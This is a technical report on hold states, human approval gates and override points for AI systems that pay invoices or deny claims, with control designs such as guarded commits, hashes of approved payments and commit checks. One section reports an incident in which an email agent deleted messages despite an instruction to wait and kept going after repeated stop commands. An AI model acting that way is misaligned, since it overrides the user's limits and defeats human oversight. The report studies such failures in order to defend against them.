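# Human override points and hold states in AI systems that take financial or legal actions

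## What a hold state is and what it replaces

Companies, banks and insurers now let AI systems prepare, and sometimes carry out, actions that move money or change someone's legal position, such as paying an invoice, issuing a refund, placing a trade or denying a claim. An action is in a hold state when the system has proposed and recorded it but no one has released it. It takes effect only after release. Hold states replace an older, simpler arrangement in which the system's decision takes effect at once. The choice between the two greatly affects how much work it takes to correct a mistake and who can correct it.

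### An invoice with new bank details

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $48,200. The invoice arrives by email with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for payment to a new account. The manufacturer's AI system reads the invoice, matches it to an order, finds that the account number differs from the one on file, and prepares the payment. Companies already sell software of this general kind. SAP, the German business-software company, says its accounts payable assistant includes an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments.

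The new details may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, but they may also come from a criminal who is posing as the supplier or has taken over its email account. This type of fraud is common. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, counts 1,217 cases of invoice and mandate fraud against business accounts in 2025, with losses of £28.0 million, or about £23,000 a case. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, put 2025 losses from the wider category of business email compromise at $3 billion.

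In a single-step design, the system acts on its decision with no human step in between. Within seconds it replaces the account number in the supplier's file, posts the payment to the ledger and sends an instruction to the bank. Each of these is a downstream write, a change to a ledger, payment network or official record that puts the decision into effect. Carrying out a downstream write is called committing the action.

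A week later the real supplier asks for its money. The manufacturer has to get $48,200 back from a stranger's account, which depends on the banks' cooperation and on whether the money is still there. British businesses recovered £10.6 million of the £28.0 million they lost this way in 2025, about 38%, according to UK Finance. These figures give a rough idea of the odds of recovering the money, but they don't separate out payments that AI systems prepared, so they can't be used to estimate how often such systems err.

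The company's own data also needs repair. The supplier's file still holds the fraudster's account number, so next month's payment will go there too unless staff restore the old number. Restoring stored data to an earlier state is called a rollback. Correcting the ledger is harder, because deleting the payment entry would put the debt to the supplier back on the books but also show $48,200 in cash that is not in the bank account. The accountant instead posts a new entry that credits accounts payable (the company owes the supplier again) and debits an account for money the company hopes to recover. This is a compensating action, which offsets the earlier action and leaves both on record. A refund works the same way. If the software has no screen for these corrections, someone has to ask an engineer to edit the database by hand.

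Under the other design, the system reads the same invoice and reaches the same conclusion, but it writes only a pending record, which stores the proposal with the amount, the payee, the old and new account numbers, the invoice and the email that asked for the change. The payment is now in a hold state. The bank has received nothing, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and the supplier's file still has the old account. A designer could easily hold the payment but let the new account number through, and the next payment to this supplier would then look routine.

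A reviewer opens the record, sees the two account numbers, and phones the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email. The supplier knows nothing about a new bank. The reviewer rejects the payment, so there is no money to recover and no entry to offset. If the supplier had confirmed the change, the hold would have required a phone call and delayed the payment while the record sat in the queue.

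The reviewer's screen is an override point, a named place in a process where an authorised person can stop, change, release or correct an action through the system's ordinary controls. Override points can also come after the write. For example, even a single-step design can have a function that lets an accounts clerk post the offsetting entries without an engineer. The hold state adds an override point before the write, while the payment is still a proposal.

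### A claim denial

An action can have serious consequences without moving money. Suppose a household claims for water damage and the insurer's AI system classifies the leak as gradual, which the policy excludes. In a single-step design, the system marks the claim as denied and sends the letter. This changes the household's legal position, because the insurer has refused to pay and a time limit for appeal may have started. If the leak was in fact sudden, staff can quickly set the status back to "open", but they can't unsend the letter. The insurer has to issue a new decision, and by then the household may have borrowed for the repairs or given up. With a hold, the denial is a draft on an open claim, and a claims handler who disagrees can discard it.

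*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) builds this separation into its model of delegated decisions. In its insurance example, an adverse finding on coverage goes to referral, and acting on any finding or telling the customer about it each requires separate authority. For payments, the model also splits the commit into two steps. The bank first admits the payment internally and books it against its limits, then dispatches the instruction. A payment that fails the check at the first step stays on hold, even if the earlier assessment was favourable.

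### The checker in the wire room

Holds are much older than AI agents. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposal for purchases by AI agents, points out that almost every system that sells online already works by hold and commit. A travel booking system holds a seat until a ticketing deadline, then puts it back on sale, and a hotel holds a room until an option date. A held payment also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. In *Right to History* (2026), which describes a control layer for AI agents, an expired hold counts as a rejection, while Kurz and colleagues escalate it to someone else, so neither rule releases the money without an answer.

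Banks have their own version, called maker-checker, in which one person, the maker, enters a transaction and a second, the checker, authorises it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), written for Citi's business customers, lists what the second person guards against: scams that fool one employee, stolen login details, typing errors in an account number or amount, and theft by staff. Maker-checker applies the broader principle of separation of duties, under which no one person controls every step of a process open to abuse. For wire transfers, *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (NCUA, 2017), guidance from the US credit union regulator, splits the work between an initiator, an approver and a reconciler. A credit union with too few staff may have a board member approve instead.

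The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a module for US bank examiners, extends the separation between maker and checker to the people who set access rights, who should not be able to send payments. Otherwise an administrator could create a second user and approve their own transfer. Barclays' *With Dual Authorisation payments, can the second person (authoriser) amend the transaction*, a help page for business customers, says that a checker who amends a payment can no longer authorise it, and another person has to. In the invoice example, a reviewer who corrects the account number likewise becomes the maker of a new payment that nobody has checked yet.

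One reason for the strictness is that some payments cannot be reversed. The FDIC describes settlement on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". The Federal Reserve Banks' *Operating Circular No. 5* (2026) therefore requires institutions that send instructions to a Reserve Bank to use a form of maker-checker. Their controls must require more than one authorised person, on separate devices, to initiate any Fedwire instruction.

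### When the maker is an AI system

Software has filled the maker's role before. The FFIEC's *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, part of an older handbook from the US bank regulators' joint council, describes payment messages generated by either an employee or a business application. Both kinds go to a second terminal, where an independent employee verifies them before they are sent. On this view, the checker verifies the message and doesn't need to consider whether a person or software wrote it.

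But the application in the handbook passed on an order from a customer or a colleague. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, trace AI in payments back to the 1980s and find that through the 2010s it scored and screened payments while people still initiated them. An AI agent itself decides that the invoice is due and that the new account belongs to the supplier, so the checker is now the first person to consider the payment. Because a language model samples its output, the same invoice can also yield a different answer on another run.

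Control of the credentials also changes, which may be the most practical difference. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software development. The person who approved a change to a program used to hold the login session that put it into effect, so approving and executing went together. With an AI agent, the agent's process may hold that credential while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the change can go ahead without approval. Similarly, if the manufacturer's AI system holds the bank login, a pending record on a reviewer's screen is only a notice. The payment is really on hold only if the system cannot reach the bank until the reviewer releases the payment.

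Replacing the human maker with an AI system also leaves only one person, the reviewer, where there were two. An AI system and a single reviewer would not meet a literal reading of the Federal Reserve Banks' requirement for more than one authorised person. The circular binds only the institutions that send instructions to the Reserve Banks, so a manufacturer paying a supplier through its own bank can set its own rule, but it should recognise that it has gone from two human judgements to one. Deterrence, which Kayhan counts among the merits of dual approval, does not carry over to the AI maker, because a model does not fear being caught.

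An AI maker can also fill a queue much faster than a person can empty it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, engineering guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns that sending every agent action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing only high-risk actions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation on AI in June 2026 whose advice on human oversight reflects the same limit, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

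### Approval, monitoring and later review

People use "human oversight" and "human in the loop" for arrangements that would do quite different things for the $48,200.

In a hold state, the system cannot commit a payment until a reviewer approves it. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), an essay on automating invoice work, uses the term in this sense. The system handles routine cases alone and escalates those above a threshold of risk or uncertainty to a reviewer, who can correct or approve the outcome before it becomes final. Kurz and colleagues give an example with invented units, in which a bank lets the system release payments of up to 50 by itself, so a payment of 60 goes to a person.

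Monitoring leaves the payment free to go ahead unless somebody steps in. Whether it can prevent anything is a matter of arithmetic, which Kurz and colleagues write as a condition:

*τ*<sub>d</sub> + *τ*<sub>n</sub> + *τ*<sub>a</sub> + *τ*<sub>s</sub> ≤ *T* − *t*<sub>e</sub>

The left side is the total time it takes to detect a problem, notify someone, assess the case and stop the payment. The right side is the time between the event (*t*<sub>e</sub>) and the commit (*T*). Stopping the payment also requires that a person with the power to stop it is on duty and has enough information to judge it. Say the four steps take 5, 10, 45 and 5 minutes, or 65 in all. If the manufacturer sends its payments in a batch at five o'clock and the system queues this one at nine in the morning, a monitor has eight hours and can easily stop it. If the system pays within two seconds, the same monitor with the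 same dashboard can't stop the payment in time.

Later review begins after payments have gone out. In the credit union guidance, the reconciler does this work by comparing the institution's records with the payments actually made. A reviewer at this stage can find the fraud, start the recovery, correct the supplier's file and change the system so that the next altered account number gets more attention, but cannot stop the first payment. If an AI system pays in two seconds, the human oversight its company advertises is therefore later review, whatever the reviewer's job title.

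### Where the views part

Davidovic and Tourpe see the main danger as letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls. They propose that the AI system form the intention to pay and that a separate layer of fixed rules authorise the payment before the money settles. A hold state is one way to enforce that separation, but their argument does not by itself require a person to approve the payment, and the industry disagrees about whether one should. Deloitte's *AI operating models in banking* calls many existing control objectives "load-bearing" because they preserve safety and accountability as well as making up for human frailty. WNS, an outsourcing company, expects AI decisions to replace maker-checker, with people handling only the exceptions.

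Those who favour holding would keep a consequential action in a pending record until a person confirms it, at least where a mistake would be damaging or hard to undo. Others would let the system act at once and focus on finding and reversing mistakes, arguing that most actions are correct and that delay also does harm. Advocates of full automation would remove the person from individual decisions and have automatic checks, whether fixed rules or other models, allow or block each action.

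## The case for holding an action until a person confirms it

The case for holding an action is that a mistake costs least to correct before the system acts, and that a named person with the authority to spend the company's money makes the decision.

In the invoice example, catching the fraud before the write took one phone call. After the write, recovery is uncertain even with official help. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team tries to freeze stolen money. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that the team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million of it, or 58%. At that rate, about $20,000 of the $48,200 would not be frozen. The true odds of recovery may well be worse, since the rate covers only incidents that reached the team, and frozen money still has to be returned to its owner.

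A hold also determines when someone looks at the payment. In a single-step design, correction starts only when someone notices the mistake, which took a week in the example.

One argument for requiring a person's approval is that an AI system can match an invoice to an order but cannot be held accountable for the result. A reviewer has a spending limit, can explain the decision to an auditor, and can lose the power to approve if they use it carelessly. This accountability depends on the company knowing who approved the action. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026), a tutorial on Microsoft's platform for AI agents, gives three tests of a real approval gate. The agent must stop before it acts and stay stopped even if the software restarts, the decision must belong to a named person rather than a shared key, and a record must show what that person saw. If the approval service accepts a shared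 key, anyone who finds the key can approve a refund.

Neither argument helps much if reviewers approve without reading, and a hold delays good payments along with bad ones.

### An instruction to wait is not a gate

Telling an AI agent to wait is the simplest way to hold its actions, but it can fail. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", described one such failure in February 2026, in posts reproduced by Willison (2026). Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Her screenshots show that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and sent three more messages by 6:03 telling it to stop, while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had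 to run to the computer.

According to Yue, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. She says the condensed version no longer contained her instruction. This is one user's diagnosis of one incident, but it is plausible, and it would apply equally to a payment. The instruction was only text that the model read, so the agent could delete messages whether or not that text was still there.

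Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the same lesson from the case and builds a control that does not depend on the model's memory. A separate program stores the user's rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") outside the agent, where compaction cannot erase them, and checks each tool call against them before passing it on. Microsoft (2026) lists a similar control for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, in a roadmap entry from September. A switch on each tool makes the agent pause for approval, "independent of the agent's instructions". One option is to approve for the whole session, which would be a poor choice for payments if approving the first payment also allows a second.

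The case is also relevant to the design of stop buttons. Yue had written "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". According to PC Gamer, another user told her that the single word "stop" would have aborted the agent's work. If that user was right, a working override point existed, but Yue did not know how to use it.

### From proposal to correction

In an enforced hold, the software stores a status for each payment and limits who may change it. The table shows every status the $48,200 invoice could reach. The "payment service" is ordinary software, separate from the AI system, and only it has the bank login.

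| Change of status | Who may trigger it | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed to held | The AI system proposes; the payment service stores the proposal | The exact payment, the evidence, the time and the deadline |
| Held to approved | A reviewer with a high enough spending limit | Name, time, reason, and the version on the screen |
| Held to approved with edits | One reviewer edits; a second approves the new version | Both versions and both names |
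| Held to rejected | Any reviewer for this type of payment | Name, time and reason |
| Held to expired | A timer | The deadline, and whom the system had notified |
| Approved to committing | The payment service, after the commit check | The approval it relied on, and the instruction it sent |
| Committing to committed | The payment service, on the bank's confirmation | The bank's reference and the ledger entry |
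| Committing to failed | The payment service, on the bank's refusal | The bank's reason |
| Committing to outcome unknown | A timer, when the bank does not answer | The time of the request and of each later query |
| Outcome unknown to committed or failed | The payment service or finance staff, after checking with the bank | The bank's answer and who obtained it |
| Committed to corrected | An accountant, with a second person's approval | A reversing entry that points to the original |

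An ordinary invoice passes through only the proposed, held, approved, committing and committed states. An edited payment needs a second reviewer, as in maker-checker. Rejected and expired records stay closed. If the supplier later proves the new account is genuine, the AI system or a clerk makes a new proposal, so nobody can revive an old one after the facts have changed.

A company can build the hold into its ledger, as described in *Two-Phase Transfers*, part of the manual for TigerBeetle, a database that stores financial accounts. A pending transfer of $48,200 reserves that amount without changing the posted balances. A second transfer either posts the money or voids the reservation. If neither happens before a time limit, the reservation expires and the full amount returns to the original account. The second transfer can also post part of the sum. If the reviewer finds that the supplier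 delivered only $40,000 worth of goods, the ledger posts $40,000 and releases $8,200. The database accepts only one resolution, so if two reviewers click "approve" and "reject" at the same moment, they cannot both succeed. It also rejects a reservation that would overdraw an account barred from going negative, so the company learns of a shortage of funds when the AI system proposes the payment, not after the reviewer approves it.

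"Outcome unknown" needs its own status because a missing answer does not mean that the payment failed; the connection may have dropped after the bank acted. Connected Payments, a payment platform from the Australian bank CBA, queues such cases and checks what happened to the original transaction. If the transaction was declined, the platform does nothing more. If it went through, the platform sends a request to cancel it and repeats the cycle until the cancellation succeeds, the retries run out or the settlement date passes. A manufacturer that still owes its supplier might prefer to let the payment stand, but it should also check the original payment before sending another, or it may pay twice.

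*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a study of agents that change stored business data, points out that a call can be approved and report success but still leave a result that nobody approved, so even a "committed" status can be misleading.

The study's remedy is to record the approved outcome before the action and compare it with the actual result afterward. For the invoice, this means reading back the ledger, the supplier's file and the bank's confirmation before marking the payment as committed. In tests on twelve business tasks, EffectMatch, the system that uses this method, accepted every run without a fault and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

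### What the pending record contains

The reviewer decides on the basis of the pending record, and the payment service later acts on it. For the invoice it would hold:

- an ID, a version number and the current status
- the exact payment, with the amount, currency, payee, date, and old and new account numbers
- any other write that goes with the payment, here the change to the supplier's file
- the invoice, the matching order and the email that asked for the change, as the AI system received them
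- the AI system's stated reason, the model version and the rule that caused the hold
- the role that may approve, the deadline and what happens when it passes
- every decision so far, with the person's name, the time, the reason and the version they saw

The original documents matter because the AI system's summary may leave out the detail that would alert a reviewer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to business software, also saves the "resolved entities", meaning the customer or supplier that the system matched to a name. If two suppliers on file are called Northern Steel, the reviewer needs to know which one will get the money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would add a note on how to undo the action, which might be especially important for a wire transfer because it can be hard to reverse.

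In outline, the code that creates and releases a record could look like this:

```
propose(payment, evidence, reason):
    record = new record with
        status        = "held"
        version       = 1
        payment, evidence, reason
        approver_role = role_for(payment)
        expires_at    = now + 3 days
    save(record)
    notify(record.approver_role, record.id)
    return record.id

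release(record_id, version_seen, user):
    in one database transaction:
        record = load_and_lock(record_id)
        require record.status == "held"
        require now < record.expires_at
        require version_seen == record.version
        require user is signed in
        require user has record.approver_role
        require user did not edit this version
        record.status = "approved"
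        add (user, now, version_seen) to record.history
```

The AI system can call `propose`, but it gets back only an ID. It has no access to `release`, which checks the reviewer's own login. The version test covers the case where a colleague changes the record after the reviewer opens it but before the reviewer approves it. Neither function makes a payment. The payment service picks up approved records and runs the commit check because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, a log entry recording that Alice approved does not identify what she approved.

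### Waiting for days

A program can pause by keeping its place in memory until the reviewer answers. The Agentic AI Foundation finds that this works on a laptop but is fragile in a company's data centre, where network equipment closes idle connections and each software update shuts down the waiting process. According to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, saved data and scheduled tasks survive a restart, but variables and timers in memory are lost.

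An AI agent can save its work and stop running while it waits for a person's approval. *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026) shows how to do this on Microsoft's cloud. The program saves its progress after each step. At the approval step, it waits for either a decision or the end of a 72-hour timer, and it uses no computing power in the meantime. Once the reviewer answers, the program starts again from the beginning, but it reads the saved results of completed steps instead of repeating them.

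For payments, the saved result is essential. If the program ran the language model again on resuming, the model might interpret the invoice differently, and the reviewer's approval would then apply to a payment they had never seen. *Agent-First Tool API* likewise restores the saved call after approval, so that its details cannot change during the wait. Its agent can work on other tasks in the meantime, but these should not depend on the payment going through.

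Sattiraju warns that the Microsoft service limits several kinds of saved data to 16 KB, which an AI system's analysis can easily exceed. The full text therefore has to go into separate storage, and the pending record needs to identify the exact stored copy that the reviewer read.

Someone also has to remember that the record is waiting. The examples in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* send a reminder after four hours, escalate to a manager after 24, and expire the request after seven days. Each timer first checks that the record is still waiting. Whoever receives the escalation needs the authority to approve the payment, and the request should expire early enough before the invoice is due for someone to propose the payment again.

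### When nobody answers

If nobody answers a request to approve a payment, the system should normally treat the silence as a rejection. A genuine payment can still be made the next day, perhaps with a late fee, but money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. Paying without an answer would also help a fraudster who sends an invoice just before a holiday. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists sending money among the actions that must wait for explicit approval, and suggests following an unanswered request with another reminder, an orderly stop or a "safe default", which for a payment would mean not paying.

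Banks already apply this rule to suspicious cheques. Under a service called positive pay, a business uploads a list of the cheques it has written, and the bank asks the business about any that do not match. Chase's *Fraud protection services* states that the bank returns all of these unpaid if the customer makes no decision by the cutoff. According to CBNA's *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, CBNA does the same for cheques and electronic debits (money leaving the account) but accepts electronic credits (money coming in).

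Under NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* (2025), the default is the opposite, and the bank pays any cheque the customer has not rejected by noon. The defaults probably differ because Chase asks only about cheques that fail to match, while NBH Bank lists every cheque the customer has written. Nearly all of those will be genuine, and returning them by default would bounce a day's worth of cheques whenever the clerk was ill. Treating silence as rejection therefore suits a short queue of doubtful payments. A company that held every invoice for confirmation would soon come under pressure to let the unanswered ones through.

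A programmer can also accidentally write a program that pays when nobody responds. In Cloudflare's basic example, the program waits up to seven days for approval of an expense, then processes it without checking whether anyone approved it. A later example on the same page checks for an approval first and stops if there is none. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the later example implies, anyone who copies the basic example will pay expenses that nobody approved.

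Waiting for a person's approval sometimes causes harm. In Sattiraju's example, a company's live computer system fails at two in the morning. The AI agent finds the cause within seconds and proposes a repair, but the engineer on call wants to review it at a desk and approves it at nine. Customers could be without the service for those seven hours. A bank faces the same problem if its AI system detects someone emptying a customer's account and proposes to freeze it. Each minute of delay costs the customer money, and staff can lift a mistaken freeze later, so the bank would do better to freeze the account at once and have a person review the freeze straight afterwards.

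Claims need a different rule. When a proposed denial expires, the claim should stay open and go to someone who has to decide it. Keeping it open protects the household from an unreviewed refusal, but that alone leaves them with water damage and no decision.

### Override points for finance and legal staff

An override point is useful only if the people who need it know it exists, are allowed to use it and know when it stops working. A company can set this out in a table and build a screen for each row. The table below covers the invoice and the water-damage claim.

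| Override point | Who may use it | What it does | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, edit or reject | Reviewer within their spending limit | Releases, changes or ends a held payment | The record expires |
| Withdraw an approval | The reviewer or a finance manager | Puts an approved payment back on hold | The payment service starts to commit |
| Pause the AI system's payments | Any finance manager on duty | Stops all new commits; proposals still queue | A manager lifts the pause |
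| Settle an unknown outcome | Finance staff with access to the bank account | Marks the payment as committed or failed | The bank's answer settles it first |
| Reverse a US bank transfer | Finance staff, with a second approver | Asks for the money back through the same network | 24 hours after noticing the error, and five business days after settlement |
| Post a reversing entry | Accountant, with a second approver | Offsets the ledger entry and keeps both | No fixed limit |
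| Restore supplier details | Staff who maintain supplier files | Brings back the old account number and holds other payments to that supplier | No fixed limit |
| Withdraw a claim denial | Claims manager or legal staff | Reopens the claim and sends a corrected decision | As long as law and policy allow |

The time limits on reversing a transfer come from Nacha, which sets the rules for ACH, the US network for routine bank transfers. *ACH reversals*, a guide from the payments company Increase, explains that both limits apply, that Nacha accepts reversals only for certain errors, and that the receiving bank can send a reversal back because it is just another transfer on the network. In the invoice example, the supplier complained after a week, about when the window for reversal closes.

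Without such screens, an engineer with access to the database has to make the correction. Suppose the engineer changes the status of the $48,200 payment from "paid" to "cancelled". The bank still has no request to return the money, the ledger may no longer agree with the payment table, and the old status is lost unless the database keeps a separate log. The engineer has also made an accounting decision that no accountant reviewed, using access that would let them change any other payment the same way.

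Accounting software offers a safer way to correct a transfer. In Intacct's *Reverse a funds transfer*, a member of the finance staff clicks "Reverse", chooses a date and can add a note. The program then posts the reversal and marks the original as reversed. Staff can't undo a mistaken reversal, so they have to enter the original transaction again. TigerBeetle's *Correcting Transfers* describes a stricter system, in which no one can modify or delete a transfer and every correction is a new transfer.

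Engineers will still sometimes have to repair data, for example when a bug leaves a record in a status that users can't change from any screen. The company can treat that repair as another override point, with a request from finance, a second person's approval and a copy of the data before and after.

### How current frameworks pause an agent

Developers used to build holds themselves. *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API* (Van Johnson, 2026) describes teams combining a queued job, a database flag and a custom admin panel. Several widely used frameworks now include a built-in pause, but they differ in which parts of the hold they leave to the company.

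*Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is an example for Temporal, a system that runs long processes reliably. The process waits for a message with the decision and accepts it only if its request ID matches the pending request, so a late answer to an earlier request cannot release the current one. If no answer comes within five minutes, the request ends without the action. That limit is long enough for a demonstration but too short for an accounts department. The approval command takes the process ID, the request ID, the decision and a comment, but it doesn't check who is approving, so a company would have to add its own login check.

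Cloudflare's version can wait months for approval and can require several approvers, with a check that stops one person from approving twice. But the "Approve" button in the sample code always sends the name "admin", whoever clicks it. The audit table has columns for the decision, the name, the time and the reason, but none for what the reviewer saw, so code copied without changes would fail two of Bertram's three tests.

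On Microsoft Foundry, a developer can mark a tool as requiring approval. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that the agent then returns a request with the tool's name and arguments instead of running the tool, and the company's own application must collect the answer and pass it back. Bertram finds that Foundry has no approver role and no built-in record of approvals, so the company must build both. The company must also switch off shared keys. Old keys can keep working for minutes or hours after the change, so Bertram advises testing one before relying on the approval step. Other frameworks use a similar pause. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes one that also covers agents working under other agents, with every request appearing at the top level.

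Laravel, a framework for web applications, added approvals to its AI toolkit in July 2026. Laravel News' *Laravel AI SDK Adds Human-in-the-Loop Tool Approval* gives the example of a tool that issues refunds of up to $20 by itself and needs a manager's approval for larger ones. The reviewer can approve, reject or edit the tool call, and the toolkit blocks a second decision on the same call. Reviewers can edit and approve in one step, so a company that wants a second person to check the edit has to add that rule.

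Laravel also pauses individual calls, not the whole step. Suppose the AI system asks in one step to pay the supplier and update the supplier's bank details. If the developer has marked only the payment for approval, the bank details change immediately while the payment waits. The developer can prevent this by marking both tools for approval, or by combining them into one tool that needs a single approval for both actions.

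## Tying an approval to the action that is carried out

A reviewer's approval can be genuine and still not cover the payment that goes out. Suppose the supplier in the invoice example confirms by phone that it has changed banks. On Monday afternoon a reviewer, Alice, approves a payment of $48,200 to the new account for Tuesday's batch. Overnight, the supplier might email a corrected invoice for $52,800, and the AI system might update the payment. A second email might arrive with yet another account number, or the finance director might cut the amount that one person may approve to $25,000. In each case, the log on Tuesday morning has the same line, "Alice approved payment 7731", and a payment service that checks only for that line will send the payment.

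The line is true, but it describes an event on Monday. Before relying on it, the payment service has to check which amount and account Alice approved, what evidence she had and which company rules applied. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore store each approval as a structured record that software can test against the payment about to go out. They call this design a guarded commit, and the test is called a commit check. The version number in the `release` code above protects Alice from changes made while she is still reading, and the commit check covers the time after she clicks "approve".

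### Keeping the bank login away from the AI system

A commit check, like the hold itself, is useless if the AI system can reach the bank directly. In a guarded commit, only the commit adapter holds the credential, as the payment service does in the invoice example. The design also relies on three other trusted parts: a manager that fixes the rules for each transaction at its start, a validator that works out which approvals each route to payment needs, and a service that adds records to the ledger of approvals. The AI system and the software that schedules its steps are outside this group. An attacker who took over the AI system could block payments but could not forge an approval or get past the check.

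Bindschaedler and colleagues assume this separation and leave each company to achieve it, but they sketch several ways to do so. The manager can issue a short-lived token that works only for one step of one transaction and one exact payment, and give it only to the payment service. The company can configure its network so that the AI system's machines cannot reach the bank and a gateway forwards only payments with a valid approval. It can also run the AI system in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the login, where the system can only request a payment.

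If a manufacturer's bank issues an ordinary login, the manufacturer cannot restrict that login to one payment and would depend on the network rule and the sandbox. It should also keep bank passwords and login codes out of any mailbox the AI system reads for invoices.

### Recording exactly what the reviewer approved

The approval record identifies the payment by its hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the payment's data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a different one. With a modern hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second payment with the same hash.

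When Alice approves the payment, the software calculates a hash of it, including its amount, currency, payee, account number and date, and stores the hash in her approval record. On Tuesday, the payment service calculates the hash again from the payment it is about to send. If the amount has changed to $52,800, the two hashes differ and the service does not send the payment. European payment rules require a similar link between a customer's approval and the amount and payee.

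A hash also changes when only the formatting changes. "$48,200" and "48200.00" mean the same but have different hashes, so the program must first write every payment in one fixed form, such as whole cents with a currency code. The form must include everything that matters, because if it left out the account number, for example, a payment to a different account would have the same hash.

The approval record also identifies the evidence in the pending record and the version of the screen that displayed it, so an auditor can later reconstruct what Alice saw. This works only for evidence that passed through the system. Alice's phone call to the supplier, the most important check in the example, will be missing from the record unless she adds a note.

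Someone who could change both the payment and the stored hash could still make them match. The ledger of approvals is therefore append-only, meaning the software can add records but cannot change or delete old ones.

An edited approval needs three hashes. Suppose Alice finds that the supplier delivered only $40,000 worth of goods and lowers the amount. The record then contains:

- *H*<sub>pre</sub>, the hash of the payment that the AI system proposed, for $48,200
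- *H*<sub>Δ</sub>, the hash of Alice's change, from $48,200 to $40,000
- *H*<sub>post</sub>, the hash of the payment after the change, for $40,000

Before saving the record, the software applies the change to the original payment and confirms that the result matches *H*<sub>post</sub>. The payment service will then send only the $40,000 payment, and an auditor can see what the AI system proposed and what Alice changed. Under maker-checker, a second person must also approve the new amount. Bindschaedler and colleagues design for one decision at each approval point and leave approvals by several people to later work. A company could add the second approval by requiring a second person's record with the same *H*<sub>post</sub>.

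### Four conditions before the payment goes out

The payment service makes the payment only if four conditions hold:

1. **The approval fits the route.** The company's plan lists every route to a payment and the approval that each one needs. An invoice with familiar bank details might need only a budget holder, while one with new details also needs someone who maintains supplier files. Trusted software, never the language model, records which route the payment took. An approval from another route does not count.
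2. **The rules match.** Alice decided under the version of the company's rules, and the state of the ledger, that the manager fixed when the transaction began.
3. **The payment matches.** Its hash is the one in the approval record or, after an edit, *H*<sub>post</sub>.
4. **Any shortcut is valid.** If the approval comes from an earlier decision or an automatic rule instead of a new human review, it has to pass further tests.

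The payment service can use an approval only once in a transaction. If a condition fails, the service blocks the payment and sends it back, usually for a new review.

The second condition might surprise the finance director, because the service tests a payment proposed on Monday against Monday's spending limits, even if the limit fell overnight. The manager fixes the rules at the start, which keeps them from changing partway through a transaction. To apply the $25,000 limit to payments already waiting, the director has to have staff cancel and restart them, or add a separate check of the current limit.

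No coding agent, rule checker or workflow engine in Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison meets all four conditions as supplied, although a company could configure some workflow engines to close individual gaps. Meeting the conditions shows that a valid approval covers the payment, but the reviewer could still have been wrong to give it. If Alice had phoned the number in a fraudster's email and believed the answer, the payment would still meet all four conditions.

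### Facts that change after the approval

The four conditions compare the payment with stored records, so they can miss a change in the outside world. A colleague might pay the same invoice by hand on Monday evening. The supplier might report that someone has broken into its email account, or Alice might move to another department and lose her authority to approve payments. In each case the payment is still identical, so its hash still matches.

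To catch such changes, the payment service has to check a few facts just before it pays. For the invoice, it would check whether the invoice is still unpaid, whether anyone has blocked the supplier, whether the account number on file has changed since the approval, and whether Alice still has her authority. The list should be short, because every extra check can stop a good payment. For example, if any new email from the supplier reopened the review, a question about a delivery date would delay the payment.

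Online purchases have the same problem in a milder form. In its guide *Search products and complete payments with Universal Commerce Protocol*, Stripe tells developers to compare the seller, products, quantity, currency and final total with what the buyer expects before requesting approval, and to stop if anything differs. A manufacturer whose payments can wait for days also needs a check after approval.

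In outline, the payment service's code could look like this:

```
commit(record_id):
    in one database transaction:
        record   = load_and_lock(record_id)
        approval = approval_in_ledger(record_id)
        require record.status == "approved"
        require approval is unused
        require approval fits the route of this payment
        require approval.policy_version == record.policy_version
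        require approval.payment_hash == hash(record.payment)
        require invoice is unpaid and supplier is not blocked
        require approver still has authority
        mark approval as used
        record.status = "committing"
        record.key    = hash(approval)

    answer = bank.pay(record.payment, record.key)

    if answer is "paid":      record.status = "committed"
    if answer is "refused":   record.status = "failed"
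    if no answer in time:     record.status = "outcome unknown"
```

The service saves the "committing" status before it contacts the bank. If the computer then crashes, the service finds this status when it restarts. The payment may or may not have gone out, so the service should treat the outcome as unknown and not simply retry the payment.

### When the bank does not answer

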